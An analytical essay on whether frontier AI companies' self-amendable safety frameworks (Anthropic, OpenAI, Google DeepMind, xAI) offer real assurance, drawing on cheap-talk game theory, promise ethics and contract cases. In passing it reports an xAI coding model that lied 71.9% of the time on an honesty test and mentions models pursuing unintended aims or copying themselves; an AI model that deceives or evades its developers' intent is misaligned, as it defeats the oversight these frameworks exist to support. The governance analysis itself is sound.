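# Whether AI safety commitments a company can change at will give any assurance

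## What the commitments are and who can change them

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since September 2023, a growing number of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. Each company wrote its own framework, and Anthropic calls its framework voluntary.

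Because an AI company writes its own safety framework, the framework is a revisable commitment, meaning a public undertaking that the company may change or withdraw without anyone else's consent. People disagree about how much such a commitment is worth. Some argue that a company is not constrained by a rule it can waive. Others reply that going back on a public commitment harms a company, because customers, officials and its own staff notice. Much of the dispute depends on facts about the documents, starting with what they contain and who may amend them.

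### What a safety framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. In a typical framework, the company names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. It then lists the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches a threshold, such as protection against theft of the model or limits on what users can get out of it. Most frameworks also give conditions for holding a model back when the safeguards are not ready.

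METR found that all twelve frameworks had a policy on updates, but only nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

The commitments take an if-then form. In an example from a primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model,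 or even store it, until it can.

Testing whether the "if" condition has been met is hard. The ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but it can't be run. Evaluators instead use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and treat a poor score as evidence that the model is still well below the threshold. Under a voluntary framework, the company chooses the test and the safety margin and interprets the result.

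One such condition has already been met. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in one way by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI's stated rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI tested the model and publicly reported the result, and was also responsible for specifying which safeguards would meet the standard.

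### Who may amend the frameworks

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic designed to be financially disinterested and gave authority over the selection of directors. The company must record the differences in a changelog and publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give advance notice.

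The Trust has no veto over changes to the policy, but the policy does give it a veto in two other cases. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which are periodic public assessments of the dangers its models pose. It also needs approval from both the Trust and the board for a Risk Report when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already create. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases.

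OpenAI changes its framework through its ordinary decision process. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A committee of the board can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year but sets no notice period for changes. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it would adopt the new version under this same April 2025 procedure.

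In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that it would also update the new document as models and rules develop.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific of the three about who decides. The company reviews it at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has materially declined. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. Google DeepMind does not name those bodies or state that they must approve the changes. It also states no notice period. Version 3.1 was published on 17 April 2026 and gives no separate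 effective date. The blog post that introduced the third version in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) now bears the line "Updated April 17, 2026". Anyone relying on version 3.0 apparently had no chance to react before version 3.1 replaced it.

### Permission to revise, and permission to match a rival

When governments first asked companies for safety frameworks, they accepted that the companies could change them. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and if they do, "organisations will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates."

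The clause covers all eight paragraphs of detailed undertakings, including the most serious, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. The clause could also be read more narrowly, as letting companies change their approaches but not the three outcomes those approaches serve. Even then, a wide range of conduct would fit the outcomes, which are that companies manage risks effectively, are accountable, and are appropriately transparent. A company must publicly explain any change, but it has no deadline for doing so and nobody has to accept its reasons.

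OpenAI's framework goes further and includes an escape clause, a provision that says in advance when the company may lower its own requirements. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (the two levels in OpenAI's scheme) without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

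When the clause appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as allowing OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Fortune reported that experts were divided over the rewrite and that some praised the company for publishing it at all. The clause is narrower than Fortune's description, since it concerns the level of safeguards and has conditions attached. Still, OpenAI judges for itself whether overall risk has gone up, and the third condition requires only that its safeguards be stronger than the rival's, which is a very low bar if the rival has almost none. Outsiders can most easily check the requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change.

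Google DeepMind has a similar but softer clause. When it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are just as capable and have few protections. It has not committed to disclosing when it relies on this.

### Lock, breach and rewrite

A company breaches a commitment when it acts against it while the text still stands. It rewrites the commitment when it changes the text to allow conduct that the old version ruled out. For example, if a company has promised outside testing before every release, releasing an untested model is a breach. If the company deletes the promise first, that is a rewrite, but the model's users are no safer than they would be after a breach.

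Companies rewrite individual provisions, so one new version can loosen some and tighten others, as Anthropic's July 2026 update did. Anthropic used to require that all staff with regular clearance receive the fully unredacted Risk Reports, and now requires that at least 200 employees do. The same update requires Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it redacts the public version. Anthropic said it reduced internal access because some of the information is too sensitive for a growing workforce. That may be a good reason, and a rewrite can be honest. A company reneges when it goes back on a commitment, by breach or by rewrite, because keeping it has become burdensome.

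An escape clause lets a company relax a safeguard without breaching or rewriting its commitments. OpenAI could do this under its rival-release clause if it met every condition in the clause. If it relaxed the safeguard without disclosing the change, it would be in breach.

A lock is the power of someone outside the company to block a change to a commitment, or to enforce the previous text after a change. Several arrangements resemble locks but don't give an outsider this power.

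Anthropic's rule, board approval, is not a lock. It gives some assurance, because directors can refuse the chief executive and a hurried rewrite needs more people to agree to it. But the board is the company's own governing body, so the company can still release itself from its promise. OpenAI is a slightly harder case. By November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was describing its Safety and Security Committee as a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If the Foundation counts as an outsider, its board's power to reverse decisions comes close to a lock. It seems better to count a controlling owner as part of the company, since it shares in whatever the company gains by going back on its word, though others could reasonably disagree.

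Under Anthropic's wording, the board must consult the Trust before amending the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it can adopt a change over the Trust's objection. The Trust has some influence through its authority over the selection of directors, because a board that ignored it might later have different members, but this would not stop the change itself. The Trust's veto over certain Risk Reports looks like a stronger check. However, that veto is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the board could remove it by amending the policy after consulting the Trust.

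None of the three companies promises a fixed period of notice. If one promised to publish every change sixty days before it took effect, outsiders still could not block the change, but the company could not make it quietly without breaking the promise. The promise would have to cover changes to the notice rule itself, because a rule that the company could repeal without notice would give no protection. If it did cover them, shortening the period overnight would be a breach, and a breach of a dated, public promise is easy to spot.

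A more binding constraint would have to come from outside the company, from a law such as California's, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### Three forms of assurance

Even if nothing in the three frameworks prevents a company from changing them, they may still give assurance, meaning that they increase justified confidence that the company will act as stated when doing so requires sacrifice. Confidence based only on a company's reputation may not be justified, and keeping a commitment that requires no sacrifice this year is little evidence that the company will keep it next year.

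A commitment can give assurance by constraining the company, which means changing what it does. Evidence of this would be a case where the company wanted to train or release a model, its framework weighed against doing so, and the company held back. A company that follows its framework only when it would have acted the same way anyway has not shown that the framework constrains it.

A commitment can also reveal what a company intends or how it sees its own situation, even if it does not bind the company. OpenAI's rival-release clause constrains the company rather little, but it shows that OpenAI regards a careless competitor as a possible reason to relax its own safeguards. Similarly, in its Risk Reports, Anthropic undertakes to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

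The remaining form is notice, which means that outsiders learn of a change in time to react to it. Notice supports confidence that a commitment holds until the company announces otherwise and that the announcement will come early enough to be useful, but not that the company will keep the commitment for good. The current rules are weak on notice. Anthropic's changelog describes exactly what changed, but it may reach readers only on the day the change applies.

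Different audiences need different forms of assurance. A rival deciding whether to delay its own model needs constraint, because if it holds back and the other company does not, it loses ground for nothing. A regulator can do more with information and notice, since it has its own powers and mainly needs to know when to use them. Employees may most need a precise text, because someone who suspects a breach has to be able to point to the sentence the company broke. Someone who joined because of a particular promise would also want to know before the company removes it. Members of the public can seldom act on a warning, because they cannot inspect a model or block its release. A framework helps them mainly if it constrains the company or discloses information that someone with more power uses.

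## The cheap-talk objection

If a company wrote its own safety framework and can rewrite it tomorrow, it seems to have promised very little. Critics have turned this suspicion into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The company alone can change the text.
2. The company will want to change the text exactly when the text would stop it from doing something it wants to do.
3. Outsiders know this.
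4. Therefore the text should not alter what outsiders expect the company to do.

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, it binds nobody, and listeners can't check it at the time. The objection depends on two claims: that safety frameworks are cheap talk, and that cheap talk is worthless. Economists who study cheap talk don't accept the second claim as a general rule, so anyone making the objection has to show that it holds for AI companies.

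In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* compared that prediction with the companies' record in 2026. Hermle and Leicht argued that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and that investors and computing providers will not tolerate commitments that get in the way of returns. Even a company that starts out caring about safety must therefore, they argued, act like a profit maximiser or lose its place at the frontier.

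Hermle and Leicht also doubted that public pressure would help, noting that Meta had published no such policy and seemed to have faced no consequences. Meta did publish one about seven months later, around the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, as Wildeford recorded at the time in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. Perhaps pressure worked after all, or perhaps a framework requires so little of a company that Meta lost nothing by publishing one, as one would expect if the objection is right.

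### Whether the company alone decides

The claim that the company alone can change the text is almost literally true of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because none of them has given an outsider the power to block changes. Laws in California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but as Gallagher points out, those laws let the companies decide what the frameworks say and do not stop them from weakening the contents.

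A company does not need to amend a text that already permits what it wants to do. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how much OpenAI's April 2025 framework permits. It uses affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it possible or easy for particular people to do, and grades how hard the object pushes on each person. The grades run from *allow*, through *encourage*, *discourage* and *request*, to *demand* and *refuse*, which the person cannot work around. For example, a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass is a request, while a high wall is a refusal.

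The researchers applied these grades to the framework's effect on the chief executive (or a designee), the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the dangers OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. They found that the framework demands evaluation in none of these categories. It requests some evaluation in three and some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18.

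They graded the framework's treatment of the chief executive in the same way. The framework allows the chief executive to override or bypass the safety advisory group, and it only requests that the board's committee hold the chief executive to account. The only entry in their tables with either of the two strongest grades is the rule that the advisory group has no power to block the leadership.

Two of their other findings are weaker. OpenAI had dropped the "low" and "medium" capability levels because they played no practical part in its work. The researchers conclude that the framework *encourages* the release of models with medium capability for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since the text does not mention such models, "allows" seems the fairer grade. The researchers also write that the chief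 executive co-leads the board's safety committee, but their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding members, which does not show who sat on it in 2025.

A deeper problem is that the method largely determined the headline result, that the framework "demands nothing", before anyone read a clause. The researchers reason that the framework cannot demand anything partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no published policy could demand anything, and a statute would do so only because courts and officials enforce it. Reading the clauses does add detail about who may override whom, which differs between companies and could have turned out otherwise at OpenAI.

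Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one framework and three parties inside OpenAI, and did not systematically examine how the text interacts with regulation. Reading the text also cannot show whether a chief executive has ever used the power to bypass the panel, or what the consequences of doing so would be.

A written commitment also leaves open who decides what it means. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. It says it has no robust way to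 evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body existed to decide which reading was right before the release.

### Whether the company will want to change it

A company may sincerely publish a strict framework and still want to drop it two years later, without any change in its character. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner would choose it today but would abandon it after redoing the same calculation later. The classic paper, Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), is about government policy. The committee that awarded them the economics Nobel Prize (2004) gave tax rates and monetary policy as examples of the decisions they studied.

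A standard example is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people build there anyway, the government's best option is then to put up levees. Builders foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up with houses on the flood plain and a bill for the levees, though it wanted neither. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part of Kydland and Prescott's result was that this problem arises even in a society of identical households, with no greedy ruler and no conflicting goals.

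Invented numbers can illustrate the same structure for an AI company. Suppose the company gains 8 if customers, officials and recruits trust it to hold back a dangerous model. There is a one-in-five chance that it builds such a model, and holding back would then mean a loss of 30. The expected loss is 6, so a company that could bind itself would do so and come out 2 ahead. Now suppose the company can still rewrite its commitment. When the dangerous model arrives, it already has the benefit of the trust, so it rewrites if it would lose less than 30 by doing so. Customers, officials and recruits can work this out in advance, so they withhold their trust, and the company gets 0 instead of 2.

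So a company's power to rewrite its commitments can hurt it. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*, a plain-language primer, makes the general point that policymakers with complete discretion at every moment may do worse than those who give some of it up. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, had already described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a party can strengthen its position by giving up options, provided that others can see it has done so. A commitment is credible in this sense if keeping it will be the party's best option when the time comes. An AI company could make its commitments credible by signing a contract that costs it a large sum if it weakens its framework, or by giving an outside body the power to block such changes. The three frameworks already described include neither measure.

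Some of the record fits this account. After staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a US military programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford, who reports the case, allows that the change may have been merited but still sees it as part of a pattern in which companies make bold promises under public scrutiny and walk them back when their interests shift.

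However, the claim that a company will want to change the text exactly when it binds is too strong. Companies also revise their commitments because they have learned something. Wildeford argues that good rules are hard to write before anyone understands the harms, and a company that found a flaw in one of its tests would be wrong to keep using it just to be consistent. A company would also want to keep some safeguards even if it had promised nothing. Theft of a model's weights would harm the developer first, and Hermle and Leicht themselves grant that a safe and reliable model is often the best product to sell. The objection is still strong where holding back is expensive and the harm would mostly fall on other people, and companies wrote their frameworks for those cases.

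Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original RSP, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But if the company could have dropped the rule without consequence, it is hard to see why anyone would have felt this pressure. Either rewriting the rule would have had consequences or the people applying it took it seriously. In both cases the text was affecting them, which complicates the cheap-talk objection. This still gives outsiders little assurance, because the pressure was on the testing, which is the part they are least able to check.

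A company can also reinterpret a commitment without rewriting it. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework with an unusually clear limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, one week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Reinterpreting a commitment may be easier than amending it because it leaves no new version for anyone to compare with the old.

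### What outsiders know

Some outsiders understand that the companies can change their frameworks. Hermle and Leicht said so in 2024, and in 2025 Coggins and colleagues warned the public not to depend on OpenAI's framework. Others have probably never thought about it. Coggins and colleagues mention the Australian Public Service, which has been adopting an assistant built on OpenAI's models, and probably few of the officials who use it have studied the clause on amendments.

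Outsiders' ignorance that a company can revise its framework does not help defenders of frameworks, because confidence that depends on this ignorance is not justified. Wildeford worries about "safety washing", in which commitments make a company look safer than it is. If outsiders do not know that the text can change, the result may be worse than the objection implies, because the text raises their expectations without good reason.

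Outsiders know less than the objection assumes. They know a company can rewrite its framework, but not whether this one would or what it would lose by doing so. Even a non-binding message can be useful if it reveals some of this private information.

### When free talk is informative

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that it is a mistake to dismiss talk because it doesn't directly affect the speaker, since listeners act on it and their actions do. In their example, a firm must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows her ability, and whether the firm can believe what she says about it depends on her incentives. If she would be miserable in the demanding job without the ability for it, she has no reason to claim a talent she lacks, and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because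 it pays better, she will claim to be able in any case, and the firm learns nothing.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case between these extremes, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and their interests partly agree. The sender cannot credibly report the exact truth, because it would always shade the report in its own favour and the receiver would discount it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the sender reports only which of several bands the truth lies in. The more alike the two sides' preferences are, the more informative these reports can be.

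A vague report can be honest even when companies want to exaggerate. Suppose companies' caution ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. Outsiders want an accurate estimate, but each company wants them to overestimate its caution by 0.1. The version of the model that Wolitzky (2024) teaches in *Lecture 4* then allows two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Outsiders who hear the lower message assume the average of that band, 0.15, and those who hear the higher one assume 0.65. A company at exactly 0.3 would like to be taken for 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies above 0.3 prefer the higher message and those below prefer the lower, so none gains by lying. If companies wanted to exaggerate by only 0.02, five bands would be possible. If they wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message could be informative.

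Cheap-talk games always have another equilibrium, called babbling, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore have no reason to make their words mean anything. Farrell and Rabin thought this absurd when people share a language and have no motive to deceive. So a critic of safety frameworks has to show that companies have a strong motive to deceive, not just that babbling is possible.

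An AI company's motive to mislead probably varies from one statement to another. It has fairly little reason to mislead anyone about which dangers it looks for or which tests it runs, so a framework can be informative on those points even if nothing enforces it. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay by a supporter of such policies, defends them partly on the ground that publishing them helps outsiders judge whether a developer's policies are adequate and gives them a focal point for pressing for better ones. A company has much more reason to overstate its willingness to stop when stopping is expensive. Under cheap-talk theory, we should expect vague wording there, although vague wording can also come from honest uncertainty.

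Cheap talk does carry information in at least one large market. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than others but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they will accept less for a faster sale. The signal works because patient sellers do not want to send it. A reckless AI company has no equally clear reason to avoid looking careful.

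A framework also contains statements of intention, for which Farrell and Rabin have two tests. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If you want to eat with a friend, telling them "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests.

If a company tells a rival developer, "We will hold back a dangerous model if our safeguards are not ready", the promise almost certainly fails the first test, because the company would like its rival to believe this whatever it intends. Whether the promise passes the second test depends on what the race is like. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to work hard gives the speaker no reason to keep it, because each partner does best by slacking whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's version,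 both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if they go after a stag together, but if only one does, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8 by catching rabbits. A hunter whose promise to go after the stag is believed therefore wants to keep it. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help a good deal in such a game, but the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that it would not, since each hunter wants the other to go after the stag whatever he plans to do.

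Wildeford describes competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That remark also fits a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do but gives up if it expects them not to. If companies prefer joint restraint to a lead over a restrained rival, a conditional promise has some force even if they can change it at will. If they prefer the lead, it has none, unless the prospect of future dealings changes their incentives.

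### Careful companies and racers

A simple example shows how much outsiders could learn from a pledge. Suppose 40% of AI companies are careful and would hold back a dangerous model, while 60% are racers and would release it. Outsiders cannot tell which are which, and any company can publish a pledge to hold back.

If pledging is free, every company pledges, because a racer gains by looking careful. An outsider who sees a pledge therefore learns nothing, and the chance that the company is careful stays at 40%, as the objection predicts.

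Now suppose racers expect a pledge to hurt them later, when they break or rewrite it, and this stops half of them from pledging. Out of every 100 companies, 40 careful ones and 30 racers pledge. The chance that a pledging company is careful is 40/70, or about 57%. A company that does not pledge is certainly a racer. If the expected harm stopped nine racers in ten, the chance that a pledging company is careful would rise to about 87%.

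The cost can also put off careful companies. Suppose a quarter of them stay silent too, for fear of being tied to a badly drafted threshold. Thirty careful companies and 30 racers then pledge, and the share of pledging companies that are careful falls back to 50%. Rosenstock (2023) describes the same tension in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. A company can send a cheap signal without changing its behaviour much, while an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success. She concluded that statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent. They would have to reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and something in the companies' environment has to make that happen.

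Actual pledging looks more like the free case. Twelve companies, including xAI, had frameworks by the end of 2025. Outsiders therefore learn very little about a company from the fact that it has a framework, and even less where the law requires one. They may learn more from the differences between frameworks, since critics can more easily show that a company has broken a precise promise.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places two standard models of communication at the ends of a continuum. In one, speakers can lie freely, and in the other, they can withhold information but cannot lie. Safety frameworks fall somewhere along this continuum. Nobody can check today whether a company will stop in two years' time, but anyone can later check whether it published the changelog it promised.

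The objection does establish that the text of a revisable commitment cannot constrain the company by itself. Any company that would release a dangerous model without a framework can release it with one, after amending the document or interpreting it loosely. But the further conclusion that "the text should not alter expectations" follows only if the company loses nothing by breaking or rewriting the text. In the example, belief rose from 40% to 57% solely because half of the racers feared losses that the pledge did not itself impose. Customers might leave, officials might respond with regulation, or staff might resign. No one can tell from the framework how large these losses would be, and if they are small next to what the company would gain by releasing the model, Hermle and Leicht are right in practice.

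## Promise or statement of intention in Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

How much a company loses by rewriting a commitment depends partly on whether people think it has broken its word. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Some critics said it had broken a promise. Others, including some of its staff, replied that it had revised a policy, as it had always said it might. Which side is right depends on how a promise differs from a policy and on what Anthropic wrote.

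### What a hearer may expect

If a café owner tells you that she intends to open on Sunday, you may assume she means it, but you have no complaint if she changes her mind on Saturday. A sign on the door listing Sunday hours gives you more, because it states a policy that she will follow until she changes it. You can complain if the sign lists Sunday and you find the door locked, but not if she changed the sign last week. If she promises to open on Sunday so that you can collect a birthday cake, only you can release her from the promise, so changing the sign doesn't help her.

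A person who relies on a company's policy can complain if the company breaches it, but usually not if the company rewrites it. If the company made that person a promise, however, rewriting it without their consent also breaks it.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) why a promise has this force. In his account, a speaker deliberately leads a hearer to expect that the speaker will do something unless the hearer agrees otherwise. The speaker knows that the hearer wants this assurance and acts in order to give it, and both of them know all this. The speaker must then do what he led the hearer to expect, unless the hearer releases him or he has some special justification, even if he never used the word "promise".

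Scanlon also described weaker duties that can arise without a promise. People must take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations if those others would lose a lot by relying on such expectations. Anyone who has created such an expectation, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and an early warning is often enough. Even if a company has broken no promise, it might therefore have wronged people who relied on it.

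Contract law calls a promise illusory when its terms leave performance entirely to the choice of the person making it. In *Strong v. Sheffield*, a New York case from 1895, a creditor agreed to hold off collecting a debt "until such time as I want my money". He then waited about two years, but the court held that he had promised nothing, because he had been free to demand the money the next day.

A right to change the terms can have the same effect. In *Dumais v. American Golf Corporation* (2002), a US appeals court held that an employer's agreement to arbitrate staff disputes was illusory because the employer could alter it at will. The same year, in *In re Halliburton*, the Texas Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in which the employer had to give ten days' notice before ending the scheme and could not apply changes to disputes it already knew about. A safety framework is not a contract,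 since most readers give the company nothing in return for it. But the cases show that a promise need not be illusory because the speaker can revise it, if the speaker has limited that right.

### The pause commitment of 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Anthropic wrote in bold type, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", if its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards for their level.

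Anthropic also said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware. If a test showed warning signs and the security measures for the next level were not ready, it would stop training and analyse the risk. If a model had already passed into the next level, it would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them. It committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

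In one footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI, and would not count other companies' language models in that baseline. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which another company's dangerous model would make its own acceptable.

The same document allowed Anthropic to revise it. The board could approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company would record each change before making it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level. The only "substantial loosening" it described was for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

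Anthropic presented the policy to the British government in similar terms. In an undated statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it described the policy as a set of protocols it was adopting "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### The escape clause in version 2

Version 2.0, from October 2024, contained a much broader escape clause, which no longer required a rival to be a rogue state or catastrophe to be imminent. As GovAI explains, Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

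This nearly reverses the 2023 footnote, though the footnote concerned how dangerous a model was, and the clause concerned which safeguards Anthropic would require once a model was dangerous. Still, a reader would have concluded from version 1.0 that a competitor's carelessness was no excuse, and from version 2.0 that it might be.

Anthropic put the clause in a footnote and left it out of the executive summary of version 2.2 (May 2025), which still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. Anyone who read only the summary could easily have thought the commitment was unconditional.

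Before 2026, Anthropic had already used its right to revise the policy to loosen other parts of it. In 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the red lines had become "more implicit and ambiguous" and that the evidence now went to a chief executive with strong incentives to deploy. In March 2025 the company dropped its 2023 commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below.

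### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are far more demanding, and Anthropic said that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally. Version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights once the model could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 only recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan for models that capable includes ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, and published findings.

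GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. GovAI also notes that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories without explaining why. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

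A small part of Anthropic's pause commitment survives in an appendix, although most accounts say the company dropped it. Anthropic will delay development as needed in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It has made no commitment to wait in what may be the most likely case, in which one competitor close behind is careful and another is not.

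The appendix also makes delay depend on Anthropic's own beliefs. In the first situation, Anthropic may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This does not by itself make the commitment illusory. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the California Supreme Court held that a land buyer had made a real promise even though the deal depended on his being satisfied with the leases, because he had to judge them in good faith. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic was judging its lead honestly, and the board could amend the appendix anyway. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still had an appendix with the same title.

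The additions are mostly about disclosure. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is an internal testing method that outperforms the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. The company called these public goals that it would grade itself against, not hard commitments. It also said it would "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it had failed to reach it.

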